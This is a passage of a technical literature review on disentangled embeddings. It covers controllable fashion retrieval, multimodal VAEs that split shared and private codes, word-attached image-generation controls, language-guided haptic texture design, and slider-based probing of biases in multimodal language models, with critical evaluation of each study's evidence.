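Forouzandehmehr, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Attribute-Conditioned Multimodal Slot Factorization for Controllable Fashion Retrieval*, describe MM-slotgate, which divides a garment's embedding into four named slots for pattern, colour, category and intended wearer. A version of CLIP adapted to fashion encodes the product's text and its photograph. For each slot s, separate layers convert both codes into 128 numbers, and a learned gate g_s between 0 and 1 mixes them:

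z_s = g_s · text_s + (1 − g_s) · image_s

Training makes each slot predict its own label and penalises overlap between slots. Each slot also has a codebook, a short list of typical values, with 20 entries for colour. To search for items that share certain attributes with an example, the system ranks each item i by

score = cos(w(q), w(i)) + α Σ log P(item i has the wanted value)

where w joins the four slots after multiplying the chosen ones by three, and the sum runs over the chosen attributes.

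The tests used 50,000 products from the H&M catalogue, 5,000 of them held out for searching. They scored each system by the share of its top ten results that matched the example in every chosen attribute. Averaged over nine combinations of attributes, MM-slotgate scored 0.757, a version that mixed text and image once, in equal parts, scored 0.714, and a version with text alone scored 0.477. For colour alone, the score rose from 0.321 with text to 0.889 with MM-slotgate, because product descriptions use many names for one colour. For category, colour and wearer together, MM-slotgate scored only 0.474.

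The version that scored 0.714 mixes text and image before the same slot encoder, so it also has four slots rather than an undivided embedding. The experiment therefore compares ways of mixing and does not measure what dividing the embedding adds. Fixing all the gates at one half still gave 0.752, so learning them hardly mattered. The second term of the score also works like a filter on predicted labels, and the tests do not show how much it contributes. Filtering on the true labels scored 0.990, so a shop that has already recorded an attribute for every product has little use for a slot.

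The slots are more useful for changing a request. To find a garment like the example but in red, the system replaces the example's colour entry with the codebook entry most associated with red in the training data and searches again. It leaves the other three slots unchanged and doesn't rerun the encoder. The swap raised the share of top-ten results in the target colour from 1.9% to 29.7%, while the match rate for the example's other attributes fell by only 0.026. Changing the intended wearer lowered the match rate for the other attributes more, by 0.080. The colour edit is selective but weak, since about seven in ten results still had the wrong colour.

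### Naming the attribute in words

A user who wants pictures taken from the same camera angle cannot find them with four fixed slots. In *Controlling Embedding Spaces with Text-Conditioned Transformations*, Fioresi, Caba Heilbron and colleagues (2026) train a network that reads the name of an attribute and returns a matrix W and an offset b. The system replaces the query's embedding q with Wq + b and leaves the stored embeddings unchanged. This can work because (Wq)·v equals q·(Wᵀv), so multiplying the query by W gives the same scores as multiplying every stored embedding v by Wᵀ.

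On artificial scenes of simple shapes, mean average precision, which is higher when matching images are ranked first, rose from 33.8 for plain CLIP to 77.0. On film stills labelled for properties such as camera angle and lighting, it rose from 25.2 to 41.0. Averaging the transformed queries for two attributes, action and location, found images that matched in both better than either query alone. The network cannot handle entirely new attributes, but it handled new values of a familiar attribute to some extent. With one colour left out of training, searches for that colour averaged 58.0, against 22.9 for plain CLIP and 93.9 when training included every colour.

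*CLAY* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) needs no training. A language model lists phrases for the attribute, and the method finds the main directions along which their text embeddings vary, then compares images only along those directions. Lim and colleagues transform the stored embeddings as well as the query, because they argue that search suffers if the stored embeddings don't take the attribute into account. For a plain projection, transforming both differs from transforming only the query in how it treats length. Transforming only the query gives a low score to an item with little content along the chosen directions, but transforming both and rescaling them to equal length removes that penalty.

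### Control and accuracy

There is stronger evidence that these methods let people control a search than that they make it more accurate. Changing a mask, a slot or the name of an attribute reliably changes which items count as similar. Accuracy improves much more over a single distance trained on contradictory triplets, or an embedding not adapted to the attribute, than over specialist networks or better training methods. On frozen audio models, the masks mostly reduced the influence of the other attributes. Nearly all of this evidence comes from tags and labels. The listeners in these studies judged overall resemblance or the quality of training pairs, so it is still untested whether people who search by mood get songs that feel right to them.

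## Combining text, images, sound and touch

Plachouras and colleagues listed multimodal interaction, along with prediction and retrieval, among the things that disentanglement can help. The phrase has two meanings, and evidence that disentanglement helps in one sense does not show that it helps in the other. In machine learning, it usually refers to how a model combines information from several kinds of data, called modalities. In interface design, it refers to how a person works with a system through several channels, such as typing, drawing and touch.

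### Shared and private information

Suppose a model uses two modalities, X₁ and X₂, to predict Y. *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (2023) splits the information they provide together into four parts, a split that *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* (2026) also uses:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

R is redundancy, the information about Y that both modalities contain. U₁ is the information that only the first contains, and U₂ is the information that only the second contains. S is synergy, the information available only from both together. *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives examples of redundancy and synergy. A smile during an obvious joke is redundant, while sarcasm can come from a mismatch between someone's words and expression. Suppose the words and the face are each pleasant half the time, independently,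 and the speaker is sarcastic exactly when they disagree. Neither alone provides any information about sarcasm, but together they determine whether the speaker is sarcastic, so the synergy is one bit.

Many generative models for several modalities split the latent code into a shared part, z, which holds what the modalities have in common, and a private part for each modality, w, which holds the rest. For a photograph of a bird and its caption, z might hold the bird's colours, and the photograph's private code might hold the direction the bird faces. Neither part represents synergy. In the sarcasm example, the words and the face have nothing in common, so both would go into private codes, and a predictor would still have to learn to compare them.

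### Enforcing the division

*Disentanglement of Variations with Multi-Modal Generative Modeling* (Zhang, Shen and Wang, 2025) introduces IDMVAE, a model designed to separate a code z, shared across modalities, from codes private to each modality. It builds on an earlier VAE, MMVAE+, which reconstructs each modality from its own codes and also from the shared code of another modality. In the second case, the decoder gets a random private code, because the real one might contain the shared information and let the decoder ignore z.

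Good reconstruction still doesn't guarantee a useful shared code. For the shared code from modality m and the private code from modality n,

I(zₘ, wₙ; xₙ) = I(zₘ; xₙ) + I(wₙ; xₙ | zₘ)

Accurate reconstruction makes the left side large, but the private code can supply all of it. IDMVAE therefore adds two terms to the loss:

L = L_MMVAE+ + λ₁ L_CrossMI + λ₂ L_GenAug

The first new term is a contrastive loss that makes the shared codes from two modalities of the same example more similar to each other than to the shared codes of other examples. For the second, the model decodes the shared code of one image with the private code of another and encodes the result again, and the loss increases if either code has changed. An optional third addition replaces the Gaussian prior with a small diffusion model.

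The main test used handwritten digits on five kinds of background, each treated as a modality. Each example shows the same digit in all five modalities, so the digit is shared. The quadrant of the picture where the digit appears is chosen separately for each modality, so the quadrant is private. Chance accuracy for the digit is 0.10.

| Version | Digit read from shared code | Digit read from private code | Correct digit generated in another modality | All five agree when generated from scratch |
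|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMVAE+ | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| IDMVAE | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| Without the contrastive term | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Without the swap term | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| With the diffusion prior | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.66 |

The contrastive term gets the digit into the shared code, which a model trained mainly on reconstruction can fail to do because digits cover few pixels. The swap term hardly changes how accurately a linear probe predicts the digit from the shared code, but it raises the share of correct digits in another modality from 67% to 88%. Without the swap term, the decoder partly relied on the private code for the digit. When Zhang and colleagues combined a picture's private code with a random shared code, the output still showed the picture's digit 37% of the time without the swap term and 16% with it. As with Pati and Lerch's melodies,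 probing the code gave little indication of how the decoder would behave.

These comparisons keep the architecture and data fixed, so the two terms caused the gains. The gains may not come from cleaner separation, because the swap also trains the decoder on recombined codes, which could help by itself. All five modalities are pictures of digits, which makes this an easy case of combining different kinds of data.

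Photographs of birds with written captions are a harder case. A probe predicted the bird's category from IDMVAE's shared code with 0.82 accuracy, compared with 0.73 for MMVAE+. It predicted the direction the bird faced from the photograph's private code with 0.72 accuracy, compared with 0.61 for MMVAE+, but did no better than chance from the shared code. DisentangledSSL, which has no decoder, did slightly better than IDMVAE on category (0.83) but worse on direction (0.59).

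The third dataset contained two kinds of molecular measurement from cancer patients, and the task was to predict whether a patient died within a year. Using both codes, IDMVAE reached an accuracy of 0.718, and MMVAE+ reached 0.690. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clean separation explains the improvement. But IDMVAE's accuracy was 0.723 without the swap term, which is meant to remove overlap between the codes, and 0.691 without the contrastive term. The gain therefore came from the contrastive term, and these results don't show that dividing the code helped. A direct test would need a model with one undivided code, the same contrastive term and the same prior, because the undivided baselines, MMVAE and MoPoE-VAE, had neither addition.

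### When a modality is missing

A model can use a shared code to fill in a missing modality. *Learning Multimodal Energy-Based Model with Multimodal Variational Auto-Encoder via MCMC Revision* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which infers the shared code from whatever is present and generates the rest from it. The column for digits generated in another modality measures how well this works, with a random private code supplying the quadrant and background. But Zhang and colleagues trained on complete examples, dropped patients with missing measurements, and left the handling of missing modalities to future work.

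*CoVAE* (2026) argues that when an image is missing, standard multimodal VAEs usually generate a sharp one even if the remaining modalities contain little information about it, so the output can look more certain than it should. CoVAE gives each modality its own code and learns how strongly the codes correlate. Suppose a number in the sound's code is 1.5 and the corresponding number in the picture's code is missing, and both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If their correlation is 0.8, the missing number has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6. If the correlation is 0.3, the mean is 0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.95, so the generated pictures should vary much more.

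Other models handle the private codes differently. *Hölder++* (2026) infers the shared code first and then uses it to infer each private one, because the two are generally dependent once the data are known. *Robust Multispectral Semantic Segmentation under Missing or Full Modalities* (2026) labels the regions of an image taken with several sensors. If a sensor is missing, the model switches off that sensor's private code so that the code can't mislead the decoder.

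### Controls attached to words

Combining text, images, sound and touch can also mean that a person works through several of these channels, which raises the question of whether separated factors help them. *Wizmos* (Zhao, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) attaches adjustable controls to single words in a prompt. Someone who writes "a rose in a vase" can attach a colour wheel to "rose" and a shape control to "vase". The creator of a control defines the meaning of its settings with a measurement, a reference picture, a sketch, a colour palette or a verbal scale such as "raw" to "overripe".

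The image generator, FLUX.2 [klein], stays frozen. At denoising step t, a small network turns the setting c into a change δₜ(c), which the method adds to the activations h of the chosen word:

hₜ′ = hₜ + (‖hₜ‖/√d) δₜ(c)

Here d is the number of entries in h. For hue, the network receives the sine and cosine of the angle, so the input doesn't jump where the colour wheel wraps around. InfoGAN learned a similar encoding for the teapot's viewing angle without being given one. Training compares the generated picture with the requested value at many settings, and the trained control works on new prompts without retraining.

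The average hue error across the full range of settings was 11.4 degrees, against 32.6 for the best competing slider, but at the end of the range the two were nearly equal (9.6 and 10.1 degrees). Most of the advantage therefore comes from tying intermediate settings to a measured value. The competing sliders only control the strength of an edit, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that respacing the settings of these sliders could improve them.

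A closer test of separation compared a change to one word's activations with a low-rank change to the model's weights. Both used the same training signal and scaled in proportion to the setting. In scenes with two objects, a score for unwanted changes to the other object was 0.14 for the word-based control and 0.77 for the weight change. When a picture contained a blouse and a sweater, the weight change altered both because nothing in it specified which garment to edit. The weight change also hit its targets more accurately, with a palette error of 7.8 against 19.8, so the word-based control may have scored better partly because its edits were weaker. A fairer test would compare them at settings that change the intended object equally. The experiment also concerns separation between objects, which doesn't guarantee that changing a rose's colour leaves its shape alone.

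The controls transfer unevenly. The ripeness control, trained on bananas, missed its target by 0.5 levels on a five-level scale for new pictures of bananas, but by about 1.8 levels for pears, mangoes and peaches. Making a new control takes a median of 5.4 hours on one graphics processor, so users would mostly choose from a ready-made set.

Only software and vision-language models scored Wizmos, so the evaluation has not yet shown that its controls help people. A study could test this by giving people the same generator and goal, with either Wizmos, ordinary strength sliders or prompts alone.

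### Materials that people can feel

People judged the system for designing virtual materials presented in *Language-Guided Multimodal Texture Authoring via Generative Models* (Qian, Chang and colleagues, 2026). A user types a description such as "smooth and hard metal surface", and a text encoder converts it into a code of 64 numbers. Two decoders turn the code into vibrations for sliding a stylus and short impulses for tapping it. The user feels them through a device that pushes back on the stylus. An ordinary text-to-image model generates a picture of the material from the same description.

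Training used recordings of 100 real materials, which Qian and colleagues expanded to 2,000 examples by mixing and resampling. In the first part of the study, 17 people felt blends halfway between the codes of two materials, such as sandpaper and velvet, and rated their roughness, slipperiness and hardness from 0 to 100. If A and B are a person's ratings of the two real materials' models and X is the rating of the blend,

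t = (X − A)/(B − A)

places the blend between them when t lies between 0 and 1. This happened for 49% of hardness ratings, 41% of slipperiness ratings and 30% of roughness ratings. Blends with a rough material often felt nearly as rough as that material, or rougher.

The blends may have been better than the low rates suggest. If someone rates two materials 50 and 55 for hardness and their blend 60, t is 2, even though all three ratings are close. But participants also saw a picture made from the prompt "texture between" the two materials, which may have pulled their ratings towards the middle. The halfway test therefore can't show how well the code alone captures what people feel.

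In the second part, the participants wrote their own prompts. They mostly agreed that the results matched their descriptions and reported little frustration. But Qian and colleagues didn't test any other system, so the study doesn't show whether typing descriptions works better than adjusting the vibrations by hand.

The work by Qian and colleagues also provides no evidence that separating properties helps, because nothing in training assigns roughness, slipperiness and hardness to separate parts of the code. The picture doesn't use the code, yet participants rarely reported a mismatch between what they saw and felt. Using the same description for both may have been enough to make them seem consistent. Several participants asked for small sliders for the three properties, which the team plans to add. Comparing prompts alone with prompts plus sliders, using the same decoders, would show whether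 separate controls help.

### What language models expect to see

Named sliders can also help researchers study another model. Multimodal language models accept pictures as well as text, and companies may use them to screen people or moderate images. In *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) investigated what such models expect a trustworthy face, for example, to look like.

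They used SliderSpace to find 64 sliders for each of four kinds of picture, including faces and paintings, and kept ten of each by hand. At every step, the method moves one slider to a random position and shows the language model the pictures before and after. The model picks the better match for a word such as "trustworthy", and its choice becomes the starting point for the next step. The calculation assumes that the model chooses a new setting z′ over the current setting z with probability

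e^ℓ(z′) / (e^ℓ(z) + e^ℓ(z′))

where ℓ(z) is how well the picture fits the word in the model's judgement. Over many steps, the settings then appear in proportion to e^ℓ(z), so the sliders spend most of their time where the model sees the best match. Cherep and colleagues ran ten chains of 2,000 steps for each of 23 words and four models. A median setting of 0.5 means no preference.

For "intelligent", the median for the "Eyeglasses" slider was between 0.74 and 0.85 in all four models. For "fun", the median for the "Smiling" slider was between 0.82 and 0.87. The "East Asian" slider was below 0.5 in all four models for "attractive", "trustworthy", "intelligent" and "hardworking", which would be a worrying bias in a system that screens job applicants.

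The sampling would work with any set of sliders, provided the model's choices follow the formula. Separate sliders matter because they let the model compare pictures that differ in one respect, and because they make the results readable. Suppose a model's choices depend only on a disc's size and favor a radius of 50 pixels. With sliders for the disc's left and right edges, both sliders would range widely while staying about 100 pixels apart, and someone reading them one at a time could miss the preference for size. With sliders for size and position, the size slider would settle near 50 pixels while the position slider varied freely. People interpret a slider by its name, such as "glasses" or "smile", so a wrong name leads to a wrong conclusion.

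The slider names are a weak point. Software chose them by comparing pictures from both ends of each slider with a list of candidate words, and a language model refined them. For the "Eyeglasses" slider, the next four candidates all described beards or stubble. The facial hair slider stayed fairly close to 0.5 for "intelligent", so beards are probably not the main explanation for the "Eyeglasses" slider's effect on that measure. The "Child" slider's median for "youthful" was below 0.5 in three of the four models, which suggests that the name describes its effect poorly.

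The sliders also limit which expectations the method can find. In a check with ten descriptions of people, none of the pictures the method reached for "elderly person" matched the description, so the absence of old faces from the results is not evidence about the models' preferences. Some chains also had not converged. A standard measure of disagreement between chains is near 1 when they agree, but it exceeded 1.5 for 32% of the face settings for Gemini 3 Flash, which often gave the most extreme results.

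Cherep and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones, in which the models rated pictures or chose between them while only one slider varied. The simpler methods found weaker preferences, and their results differed most from the sampler's for words whose slider settings were correlated. Cherep and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models prefer certain combinations of features. But sliders with overlapping effects would also produce correlated settings, as the disc's edges do.

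Both approaches used the same sliders, so the difference between them comes from the sampling. Earlier work with human judges used GANSpace directions in StyleGAN, and the switch to SliderSpace also brought a newer generator with more realistic pictures. Isolating the effect of separation would require running the sampler twice on the same generator, once with the ten named sliders and once with mixtures of them, and testing which results better predict the models' choices between new pictures.
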